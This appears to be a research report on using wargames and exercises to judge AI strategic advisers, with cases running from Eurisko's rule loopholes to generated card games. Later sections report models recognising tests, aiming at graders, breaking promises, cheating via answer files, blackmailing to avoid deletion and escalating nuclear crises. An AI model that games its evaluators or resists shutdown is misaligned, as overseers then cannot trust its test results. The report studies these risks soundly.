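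The people who build and judge wargames often have a lot in common. They may follow the same doctrine, attend the same war colleges and take their missile accuracy figures from the same database. Knight and Leveson cleared their specification of known ambiguities before students, working separately, wrote interceptor programs from it. Exercise designers who all start from one intelligence estimate may not have that advantage, and a mistake in the estimate would enter every exercise.

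The measurements above apply directly to AI-run exercises, which use the same kind of judge. If language models play the opponents and judge the moves in all ten blockade games, changing the scenario will not make the models' own errors independent. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, but less than the number of companies suggests.

Who builds the exercises can matter more than how many there are. Suppose the errors of two exercises have a correlation of 0.5 if the same professional community built both, and 0.1 if different communities did. Ten exercises from two communities, five from each, are worth 2.9 independent ones. Ten from five communities, two from each, are worth 4.3. Even five exercises, one from each of the five communities, are worth 3.6, so they would serve the government better than ten from two communities.

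Ten human-run exercises would count as four to six independent judgments if they resemble Kohli's annotators, and about two if they resemble the AI judges. With 1,000 plans, the limit on the expected Goodhart effect would be between 1.5σ and 1.9σ for four to six independent judgments, and 2.5σ for about two.

### Measuring real exercises

To find the correlation, testers need cases with known results. They could describe convoy crossings from past wars, with names and dates removed, or use results from field trials. The adjudicators of each exercise would estimate the losses separately. The testers would subtract the actual losses from each estimate, calculate the correlation between the errors of every pair of exercises, and put the average correlation into the formula. Each case should cover many similar crossings, because the luck of a single crossing would look like shared error, as it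 does in Spiro's forecasts.

Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. Playing 200 plans through ten full wargames would take 2,000 games and cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more at the prices CSIS gives. Asking ten sets of adjudicators to rule on 200 written moves would be far cheaper, but it would miss errors that build up over a whole game. Twenty cases would be too few, because an estimated correlation of 0.3 between two exercises would have a standard error of about 0.2.

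Testers would also want to know which differences between exercises reduce the correlation. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a possible design. It tests programs written by twelve AI models on 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three ways of prompting, to separate the effect of each choice. Exercise organisers could likewise vary the designers, the format and the source of data one at a time.

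Testing on ordinary cases is not enough, because an adviser searches for unusual plans. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained were similarly accurate on ordinary text, and their differences became clear only when they were used to select outputs. The organisers could let an adviser train against five exercises and then play its best plans in five others from different communities. A large fall in score would show that many of its gains came from features peculiar to the first five.

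The average correlation also leaves out something important, the number of plans that fool every exercise at once. Suppose each of ten exercises wrongly approves 10 percent of 1,000 plans, and the errors have an average correlation of 0.44, so the ten are worth two. This could happen in at least two ways:

- About 47 plans fool all ten exercises, and each exercise makes occasional unrelated mistakes on the rest.
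- On 200 difficult plans, each exercise is wrong half the time, independently of the others, and no exercise is wrong on the remaining 800. Probably no plan fools all ten.

An adviser could exploit the first set of exercises much more easily, although the effective number is the same for both. Organisers can look for this weakness by submitting plans with known exploits, such as the midweek convoys or the plan that empties the fuel reserve by week 20, and counting how many exercises each exploit works in. This tests only exploits that somebody has already thought of.

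Very rare joint failures may be impossible to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail. Exercises have the same problem. If one plan in a million would cause a disaster that all ten exercises miss, a trial with 200 plans will almost certainly not include such a plan, but an adviser that searches millions of plans may well find one.

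## Whether changing the rules defeats a learned strategy

Varied exercises limit gaming only if a trick that wins one game fails in the next. The organisers of a wargame tournament tested this by accident in the early 1980s. A computer program won, they rewrote the rules to stop its tricks, and it won again the next year. More evidence now comes from language models playing games that a computer generates on demand.

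### The 1981 fleet

Trillion Credit Squadron was a tournament game based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships, choosing about 50 features for each design, such as armour, engines and guns. Two fleets then fought, and the better-designed fleet usually won whatever the players' tactics.

The game's designers thought they knew the best fleet. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that they had built a detailed linear-programming model, a standard tool for finding the best mix of purchases when costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amounts bought. The model favoured about 20 huge ships, and most players at the 1981 tournament brought similar fleets.

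Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, had never played the game. He entered 146 of its concepts into his program Eurisko, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and looked for general rules that explained why the winners won. The alterations were random at first but soon tended towards more and smaller ships with thicker armour. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

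The final fleet had 96 ships. Of these, 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of one enormous gun. Lenat gives these figures for a typical tournament battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Ships left, conventional fleet | Ships left, Eurisko's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

Most of the conventional fleet's big ships each sank one opponent in the first exchange, so Eurisko lost three times as many ships as it sank. But those losses were only 16 percent of Eurisko's fleet, while the conventional fleet lost 25 percent. The conventional fleet then had fewer guns for the next exchange, and the imbalance grew until the fifth exchange destroyed its last ship.

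Part of this strategy may have been sound. In *CT Only*, a thread on a Traveller players' forum, Pete attributes the fleet's core strength to Lanchester's law, a principle of military theory that gives great weight to numbers when every unit can fire on every other. But the fleet also relied on missiles, which the rules made unrealistically good. Housman (1982) complained in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* that missiles weighed nothing, cost nothing and never ran out. Some tournament games had gone on for 550 rounds without a result.

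### Tricks that worked only in the game

Other features of the fleet made sense only under the tournament's rules. When a ship took a hit to its crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before, whereas a crew of 99 would have fallen to 10.

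Eurisko found another trick by accident, when a losing fleet in a simulation included a lifeboat so small and agile that the winning side kept missing it. Eurisko added such a ship to its design. If the fleet was losing, the tiny ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would effectively start again. The fleet could repeat this until it was winning. Eurisko also designed a ship to destroy enemy lifeboats, with no armour, a very good targeting computer and one enormous weapon that was easy to aim.

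Neither kind of ship had to fight. Lenat's opponent in the final also had a heavily armoured fleet with few large guns, but he had no unhittable ship and nothing that could destroy one. Lenat explained the repair trick to him, and he surrendered after a few calculations.

Both tricks depend on thresholds. Two extra crew members are worth almost nothing until they keep a ship above the limit, and agility becomes far more valuable once it is high enough that the enemy can no longer score a hit. A linear model handles thresholds badly, which may be why the designers' check missed them.

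The fleet's fuel arrangements exploited the way the game ended. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists designs in the fleet that could carry drop tanks, which are fuel tanks that a ship can discard. Lenat notes that discarding them makes a ship faster but may strand it after the battle. Being stranded didn't matter in the tournament, which ended with the battle.

Lenat judged that Eurisko had found "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and doubted that much of what it found applied to real ships. This did not trouble him, because he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real warfare.

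### The 1982 rules

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to ban repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. Housman's draft rule changes also included limiting the supply of missiles, giving every shot at a fighter some chance of hitting, and removing a rule that encouraged players to fit single weapons just to absorb damage. Lenat does not record which of these the organisers adopted, but he reports that the new rules made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless.

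He told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only "a week or so" before the tournament. A week would not have been long enough for Eurisko to find a winning fleet in the first year, but it was in 1982. The new fleet was nearly the opposite of the old one. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. It won, although experienced players had jeered at it as they had at the slow, armoured fleet the year before.

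The rule change made particular designs useless, and many of the narrow rules that Eurisko had derived from them. Most of its general heuristics, or rules of thumb, still worked. One was to choose a nearly extreme solution in almost every fleet-design decision. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and its main ships were only slightly more agile than the minimum. In 1982 the same heuristic quickly led Eurisko to a ship with practically no defences, which played a key part in the new fleet.

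Lenat suggests why such a heuristic might survive a change of rules. Human designers mostly copied what works in real life, so they left much of the range of possible fleets unexplored. Eurisko had no common sense to keep it from exploring the rest. On this account, the program carried over some knowledge of where this kind of rulebook tends to have loopholes, which helped it find new ones.

### How much one case can show

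Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after about every 12 hours of running time, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent, adding that neither could have won without the other. Some of the experience that carried over to 1982 may therefore have been his rather than Eurisko's.

Nobody entered the 1982 tournament with a fleet designed by a version of Eurisko that had started from scratch, so we can't measure how much the old heuristics helped. Lenat may also have had more warning of the changes than the week's notice suggests. The surviving copy of Housman's draft dates from February 1982, five months before the tournament, and apparently comes from Lenat's own computer directory. If he read it then, he knew which exploits the organisers wanted to stop.

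Accounts of the second win also differ. In one popular version, the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships, supposedly to avoid a penalty for keeping them. Lenat's paper does not mention this, and a player in the forum thread objects that the published game had no such rules. Housman's draft would have let players abandon damaged ships, which might be where the story came from. Neither Pete nor *Note to Self* could find a list of the 1982 fleet.

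People could discover some of the same ideas without a computer. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. The case covers only one program in two tournaments of the same game, so it shows that new rules can fail to stop a determined search for winning strategies, but not how often this happens.

### Games that no model has seen

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between games on a much larger scale. Its program generates two-player card games with betting and hidden information, like unfamiliar variants of poker. The program varies the deck, the order of play, the auctions, the chances to peek at an opponent's cards and the scoring. Twelve language models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games chosen to differ as much as possible.

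They then used rank correlation to check whether the resulting ranking would hold in other games. Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original 50 |
|---|---|
| Ten more from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six games of other kinds, combined | 0.95 |

For the first row, Shadarevian and colleagues fixed their predictions before any match. The six games in the last row were three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a market and a contract negotiation. Individually, these games agreed less well with the original ranking (correlations from 0.66 to 0.88). One model in the middle of the original ranking came first in the board game but sixth to eighth in the three card games. A government that chose its adviser by a single exercise could easily pick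 the wrong one.

General ability does not seem to explain the whole result. The correlation for the six games was still 0.90 after adjusting for the models' places on LMArena, a general leaderboard for chatbots, although with only ten models the plausible range was 0.34 to 1.00. Shadarevian and colleagues could also calculate perfect play for 27 of the original games, and the five strongest models they tested broke even against it.

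These results are good evidence that strength in one game carries over to others. They are weaker evidence about gaming, because a card game doesn't represent anything beyond its own rules. A player that wins chips by exploiting an odd rule has played well. Eurisko's two victories would also count as successful transfer by this measure. Strategic skill differs visibly from skill at finding loopholes only when somebody uses the plan outside the game.

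### Checking the generated games

A generator can produce faulty games, so Shadarevian and colleagues discarded those with flaws such as one seat winning more than 65 percent of decided deals under random play. They accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates. They also had an AI model rebuild each of the 50 chosen games from its rulebook alone, and compared the rebuilt version with the original. To test this check, they planted rule changes, such as removing a legal action, in ten games. The check caught 66 of 68 harmful changes and flagged no harmless ones.

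An early audit by the researchers and eight AI systems found no fault in the game software. Later checks found a bug that affected about 1 percent of matches and a sentence in 12 rulebooks that misstated when players paid a hidden cost. Replaying matches with corrections changed no model's rank by more than one place.

Shared parts spread such mistakes, but they also make checking easier, because a tester can examine each part once instead of every game. However, these checks only compare the software with the rulebook. In the blockade exercises, they would confirm that the software counts interceptions once a week, as the rules require, but would not reveal that a real navy intercepts ships every day.

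### Three levels of change

Organisers can vary an exercise at three levels, and each removes different exploits.

| What changes | Example in the blockade | Exploits it can remove | Exploits it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Number of escorts, weather, day of the weekly check | Plans tuned to particular numbers | Tricks that work at any setting |
| Rules | Interceptions count every day, missiles run out | Tricks that need the old rule | Tricks based on rules that stay the same |
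| Kind of exercise | A negotiation or an insurer's loss model replaces the convoy game | Tricks that need turns, dice or a particular format | Mistakes in shared data, features common to all exercises |

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) is an example of how little changing the parameters may do. Two language models fought for control of a small map, using tanks, aircraft and, if they gathered enough uranium, a nuclear bomb. Every match had a new random map, and the opponents came from a pool of 15 models, but nuclear launches still won 85 percent of the 54 matches.

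A launch was secret, and it won the match unless the other side launched in the same turn. Changing the map could not alter that. A real nuclear power might survive the first strike and retaliate, and the strategy benefited because the game left out that possibility.

Changing the rules made some difference. Nuclear launches won all 18 early matches. Ricci then halved the strength of each side's base, so that two tank hits would destroy it, and changed several other rules. Nuclear launches won 78 percent of the 36 later matches, and some of the rest ended in conquest, surrender or peace. The sample was small and unbalanced, and several rules changed together, so the effect of any one rule is unclear. The rule that made a secret launch effective stayed in place throughout.

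Switching to a different kind of exercise does the most to defeat a learned strategy, but changing only the name and format is not enough. GENSTRAT's market and negotiation exercises are very different from poker, yet they run on the same software as the card games. An insurer's model and a convoy game can likewise share data, including any errors in it.

The effect of a rule change also depends on when the adviser learns about it. Moving the weekly check to midweek exposes a plan that already schedules its convoys for that time, but if the adviser learns of the move before it plans, it can choose another day. A rule that counts interceptions every day prevents the trick whether the adviser learns of it before or after planning. In 1982 Eurisko knew the new rules before it designed its fleet, so although the organisers had defeated its old plan, it could make a new one.

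### Training on many games

The GENSTRAT tournament tested models that were already trained, but the same kind of generator could also supply games for training an adviser. Shadarevian and colleagues note that generated environments are already standard in training single AI agents. Recent research has extended the idea to strategy games. In gg-bench (Verma and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes new games, and the models under test play them against an agent trained by playing itself. Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to discover general game-playing algorithms and tested them on more than 400 games.

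Neither project measured whether varied training makes strategic advice better outside the games. A simple calculation shows why it might not. Suppose the repair trick gains 40 points in games that allow repairs and loses 5 points in games that don't, because money was spent on a useless ship. An adviser that must use the same fleet in every game scores lower on average with the trick if fewer than one game in nine allows repairs. If one game in 20 does, the trick lowers its average score by 2.75 points, so training will tend to remove it.

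An adviser that reads each rulebook first can instead include the special ship only where repairs are legal, which gains 2 points on average and has no drawback. Training on varied games will then tend to teach it to look for the repair rule. If the training games contain enough different loopholes, it may learn to look for loopholes in general, much as Eurisko learned to look near the extremes. Varied training might also strengthen a habit of seeking reward in whatever form a game offers.

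The same training could teach useful lessons. An adviser trained on hundreds of games in which supplies run out, opponents adapt and plans go wrong may learn to keep reserves. Its success in new games would look much the same whether it had learned lessons like this or learned to game the exercises.

### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these possibilities, testers need a case where they can observe true quality. They could use one complicated generated game to represent the real conflict, and simplified versions of it, each missing some rules, as the exercises. They would plant some loopholes in a single exercise, some in all exercises with similar rules, and some in every exercise.

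Four groups of advisers would then train for the same length of time. The first would use one exercise, the second the same exercise with varied parameters, the third exercises with varied rules, and the fourth exercises of different kinds. Each adviser would submit a fixed plan, which the testers would play in both the exercises and the full game. This is practical with generated games, because language models in the GENSTRAT study wrote complete strategies that the software could follow without further help. The difference between a plan's two results, on a common scale, would be its Goodhart effect. Repeating the experiment with ten and a hundred times as much training would show whether variety keeps the effect small or only delays its growth.

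A second test would supply the comparison missing from 1982 by giving experienced advisers and untrained copies of the same models a new rulebook and the same short time to prepare. Varied training would have taught the advisers strategy if their experience mainly improved their plans in the full game, but it would have taught them to game rulebooks if that experience mainly helped them find the planted loopholes.

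The experiment would need many full games, because the Goodhart effect will vary between games. If it typically varies by 15 points, testers would need about 140 games per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Generated games make that number practical. Choosing which rules to leave out is harder. If testers remove rules at random, but wargame designers tend to leave out the same politics and logistics every time, the experiment will make varied exercises look safer than they are.

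## Whether AI advisers recognize exercises and aim at their graders

The case against exercises assumes a capable adviser that searches hard for high scores. To do this deliberately, an AI system would have to understand that someone is scoring it and aim for the judges' approval. Researchers measured both tendencies in 2026, though mostly outside wargames. An adviser can also gain points from an exploit without knowing it is being scored or aiming for approval.

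### Exploits without intent

Suppose one of the adviser's 1,000 blockade plans sends its convoys in midweek so that the crews can rest at weekends. That plan may win because the umpires count interceptions by the week, even though the adviser never considered how they count.

Training on scores can produce the same result gradually. In one common method, a model writes a group of answers to a task, and each answer becomes more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a share π of the answers, with an average advantage of A, then gains weight with each batch of training:

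gain in log-weight = c × π × A,

where c is a constant of the training recipe. The formula has no term for why the model behaves that way. The report's developers predicted how behaviours changed in training more accurately when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage.

If a share π of plans contain a trick that raises their score by g standard deviations, their advantage over the group's average is (1 − π)g, and that of the other plans is −πg. The formula then gives a rise of 2cgπ(1 − π) per batch in the log-odds of the trick. If 2cg is 0.1, a trick that starts in 1 percent of plans reaches half of them after about 1,100 batches. One that starts in 0.1 percent takes about 10,000, so a training run may end before a very rare trick spreads.

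An adviser's intent matters most when a government is testing the adviser and not just a plan. If the government carries out the exact plan that won, the adviser's view of the exercise doesn't affect what happens at sea. But if good results persuade the government to ask the adviser for new advice in a real crisis, an adviser that recognises exercises can advise differently then than it did when tested. It can also look for loopholes in a new rulebook straight away, while an exploit that training has reinforced may fail when the rules change. Eurisko's general heuristics fell somewhere between a deliberate search for loopholes and a reinforced exploit.

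### Recognising an exercise

If an adviser can tell an exercise from a real request, any change this causes in its behavior is an error shared by all the exercises.

The 100 exercises without a disaster put the disaster rate below about 3 percent for exercises of that kind. But if the adviser recognises half of all exercises and always behaves well in those, the disaster rate when it does not think it is being tested could be as high as about 6 percent. If it recognises nine in ten, that rate could be as high as about 30 percent.

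The published rates measure related things in different settings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), a research post, cites a figure from the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher rates for two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. On tests designed to elicit this behavior, they reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at graders in 39 to 42 percent. Because the actions were more frequent than the reasoning, some must have come without any written reasoning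 about a grader, and testers who read only a model's reasoning would miss them.

None of these figures measures how often models recognise wargames, which are usually easy to identify as exercises. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude Sonnet 4 justified an attack by citing what "the scenario explicitly states", and GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric". For exercises like this, it is more useful to ask how recognition changes what the model does.

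Many researchers have assumed that models behave better when they recognize a test. A system card for Claude Opus gives some support for this, reporting less misconduct when the model said it was being tested and more when researchers suppressed that awareness. In September 2026, however, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it recognizes that a scenario is artificial.

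The team used three public sets of tests. In one example, a clinic's AI administrator must complete patient records before an audit but can do so only by inventing data. In another, a model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that are wrong 30 percent of the time. It can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. In the third, an AI system can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. An AI judge read Gemini's reasoning, marked the runs in which the model clearly regarded the situation as contrived, and recorded what the model took the situation to be.

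Gemini behaved unethically about as often in those runs as it did overall, but the rate varied with what it thought the exercise was. It misbehaved less when it thought it had found a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly behaved as intended on the same tests.

This is a correlation, and the team had no direct evidence that Gemini's reading of the situation caused its conduct. The team concluded that such tests often cannot give even an upper or lower bound on how often a model will misbehave in real use. If recognizing an exercise always improved conduct, the disaster rate in exercises would be a minimum for the real rate. But a wargame is openly a simulation, which is one of the two readings that went with worse conduct. If that reading caused the worse conduct, an adviser could also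 be more reckless in a wargame than in a real crisis.

### Aiming at the grader

An adviser that knows it is in an exercise may still try to give its best advice. Such an adviser is hard to distinguish from one that tries to please the judges, because the two act alike whenever the judges reward good advice.

Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and papers. The first copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one feature and that the model's users or developers prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the measure was

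grader gap = rate of the feature in the first copy − rate of the feature in the second.

A model that follows its grader has a large positive gap. The competing authority matters because a model that learns only about the grader's preferences might assume that users share them. The researchers put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model may treat a statement of them in the prompt as a trap.

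The most striking result came from a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could not finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

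Before it read any documents, the later version also broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep the promise, but the other copy, which had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, mostly broke it. On neutral matters of coding style, the preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, while preferences between other pairs of authorities changed little.

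The method passed a check in which the researchers trained models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model had its largest gap for the authority it had learned to flatter. Separately, an open model trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the rates do not describe a product that a government could buy. The trend also may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. The two runs may have differed in their tasks, length or models.

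Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely, if still somewhat incoherently, taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Such systems fall short of the tireless optimiser the critics have in mind, but their behaviour still makes it unsafe to assume that an adviser ignores its judges.

### Why variety can backfire in training

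Varied exercises may stop an adviser from learning tricks, as intended, and still teach it to study its judges. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

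Suppose an adviser trains on 10,000 games. If all of them are the weekly-turn blockade game, every one can reinforce the midweek trick. If they are split roughly evenly among 100 kinds of game and the trick works in only one kind, about 100 games can reinforce it. In both cases, all 10,000 games can reinforce the habit of working out what the judges want.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line when starting frequency and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency can be offset by multiplying diversity by a roughly fixed factor.

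However, sound strategy, such as keeping fuel in reserve, also works across environments. Where the judges are right, an adviser that keeps reserves because they are useful scores as well as one that keeps them because judges like them. The second adviser gains an advantage only where the judges are wrong, for instance if all of them overrate long logistics annexes. Errors that exercises share therefore let bad plans score well in training and also reward the habit of attending to the judges over the problem.

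This argument applies to exercises only when their scores change the adviser. If the government uses ten exercises to test a finished model and nobody trains on the results, the tests cannot strengthen any habit, and varying them does not have this drawback. But a developer can easily turn a test into training by retraining its model after a poor result or, in effect, by selling the top scorer of 50 versions.

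Testing also cannot remove a habit that the model learned elsewhere, such as in training on programming tasks. Varied tests will expose an adviser that depends on weekly turns, but one that works out what each new judge wants could do well in all of them. The government has good reason to ask which exercises a developer used in training, and to keep others for testing only.

### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

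In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne showed the models descriptions of the actions but withheld their numerical values to keep the models from gaming the numbers.

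Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, only a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew, but half of these games ended well before the deadline because one side won outright. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
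| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. In one crisis over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and won with a nuclear strike. Its strikes twice became all-out nuclear war, but both times a random accident in the simulation had escalated a lesser action it had chosen.

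Twelve games is a small sample. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, all six of its wins would have fallen in the deadline games by chance about 3 percent of the time. The scenarios also differed in more than their deadlines. One deadline scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required decisive nuclear action, and another threatened the overthrow of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The models are also no longer current. Even so, a tester who had used only the open-ended games would have taken GPT-5.2 for a cautious adviser.

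The scoring rules may partly explain the violence. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won, and the game could not end in a settlement. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give way, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But conceding also lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much.

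A government choosing between Claude and GPT-5.2 by games won would have chosen the model with the higher median peak of escalation, whether or not the games had deadlines. On the simulation's scale, where strategic nuclear war is 1,000, the median peaks were about 850 for Claude and 175 for GPT-5.2 without deadlines, and 850 and 900 with them. This result did not require any model to deceive the organisers. GPT-5.2 did play for the last turn, but under the scenario's stated rules, whoever held more territory at the deadline would take everything.

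The models deceived each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation, 70 percent of its actions went beyond what it had announced. Misleading an opponent is legitimate play and may be good strategy in a real crisis, so it is not an exploit in itself. But it does show that a model can build trust before breaking it, an ability an adviser could use to game its judges.

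### Whether escalation comes from the model or the game

Wargames reveal something about AI advisers if models escalate because of their own dispositions, but they are weak evidence of the advice models would give elsewhere if a particular game rewards escalation. The political scientists Panda and Reddie favour dispositions as the explanation and point to training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson propose that the game's rewards cause escalation, because their AI players used nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit objective.

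Their games also differed from those in *AI Arms and Influence* in that players described their own moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. A menu with many rungs of nuclear escalation may suggest actions that a player would not have thought of, while free moves let players invent compromises. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

The nuclear crises show that neither the game nor a fixed disposition can be the whole cause of the models' behavior. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in other scenarios.

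Testers could measure each influence by varying it independently. They could give the players an objective or none, offer a menu or free moves, and use three models. Playing each of the 12 combinations 20 times would take 240 games, which is feasible when AI systems play every role. If escalation depended on the objective in all three models, the organisers would need to examine their game first. If one model escalated in every version, the government should worry about that model.

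### What would show that an adviser games exercises

Testers cannot tell from a winning plan alone how an exploit got into it. They have to change something that affects the score but not the real problem, and see whether the advice changes.

| Change | Adviser trying to solve the problem | Adviser with a habit learned from scores | Adviser aiming at its judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umpires count interceptions on another day, while the enemy navy behaves as before | Keeps its schedule | Keeps sailing in midweek | Moves convoys to the new gap between counts |
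| Adviser learns that judges like air strikes and that the government wants to avoid them | Avoids strikes | Carries on as before | Recommends more strikes |
| The same facts arrive as a real request | Gives the same advice | Gives the same advice | May give different advice |

The first two columns can look alike, so the testers would also have to ask whether the schedule makes sense at sea. In the last row, the two versions must contain the same facts, because an adviser that learns of a new danger should change its plan. Even if the facts match, a difference between the plans would not by itself show that the adviser wanted to please its graders. Gemini's conduct suggests that a model may simply take more risks in what it regards as a game.

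Testers would need only a handful of runs to detect a gap as large as that of the later version of o3. But if the adviser recommended air strikes in half of the exercises and in 35 percent of the apparently real requests, they would need about 170 runs of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

An adviser may also recognise the comparison as a test. When Højmark and colleagues openly stated the grader's and user's preferences, GPT-5.5 took the contrast for a test and sided with the user. Changing the adviser's beliefs through training documents is harder for it to detect, but a government would need the developer's help, because a buyer who can only send the model questions cannot retrain it.

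## What hidden and randomized judging can guarantee

To tailor a plan to its judges, an adviser has to know or guess what they reward. To make this harder, organisers can keep the judging rules secret or choose them at random after the adviser has submitted its plan. Economists and statisticians have worked out how far such measures can limit gaming. Most of their guarantees account for chance in which exercises the organisers used, but not for differences between the exercises and a real blockade.

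### Drawing one rule from ten

If organisers draw one of ten judging rules at random, a plan's expected score is its average score under all ten. A trick that gains g points under m of the ten rules therefore gains (m/10) × g points on average, whether the organisers draw one rule or average them all.

| Plan | True quality | Score under each rule | Average or expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 70 | 70 under all ten | 70 |
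| Trick that works under three rules | 60 | 90 under three, 60 under seven | 69 |
| Trick that works under all ten | 60 | 90 under all ten | 90 |

The second plan's trick earns three tenths of its 30 points, which isn't quite enough to beat the honest plan. The third plan's trick earns all 30 points, and no lottery among these ten rules can reduce that.

Averaging all ten rules and drawing one at random differ more in single results than in expected scores. A government that averages the scores from all ten rules will always prefer the honest plan to the second plan. If it draws one rule and applies it to both plans, the second plan wins 30 percent of the time. The advantage of drawing one rule is that the government pays for one exercise instead of ten, so averaging is better when it can afford all ten.

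The protection also depends on how many draws organisers make. If 20 plans use the three-rule trick and each gets its own draw, the chance that at least one is judged by a rule that rewards it is 99.9 percent. With one draw for the whole batch, the chance stays at 30 percent. Letting an adviser resubmit a plan for a new draw undoes the protection in the same way.

In training, picking one set of judging rules at random reinforces the same tricks as averaging scores across all the sets, because the average reward is the same. Either method can discourage a trick that lowers the score under the other rules, but the random draw does so only if the adviser has to commit to its advice beforehand. In 1982, about a week's notice of the new rules was enough for Eurisko to adapt.

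### When uncertainty makes people spread their effort

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses an economic model to show when this reasoning holds.

In the model, an employer pays a worker for measured performance on two tasks and wants both done. One task takes λ times as much effort as the other, and only the worker knows which. Ederer and colleagues prove that if the employer publishes contracts in which pay rises in proportion to performance, no menu of these contracts will get both types of worker to do some of each task.

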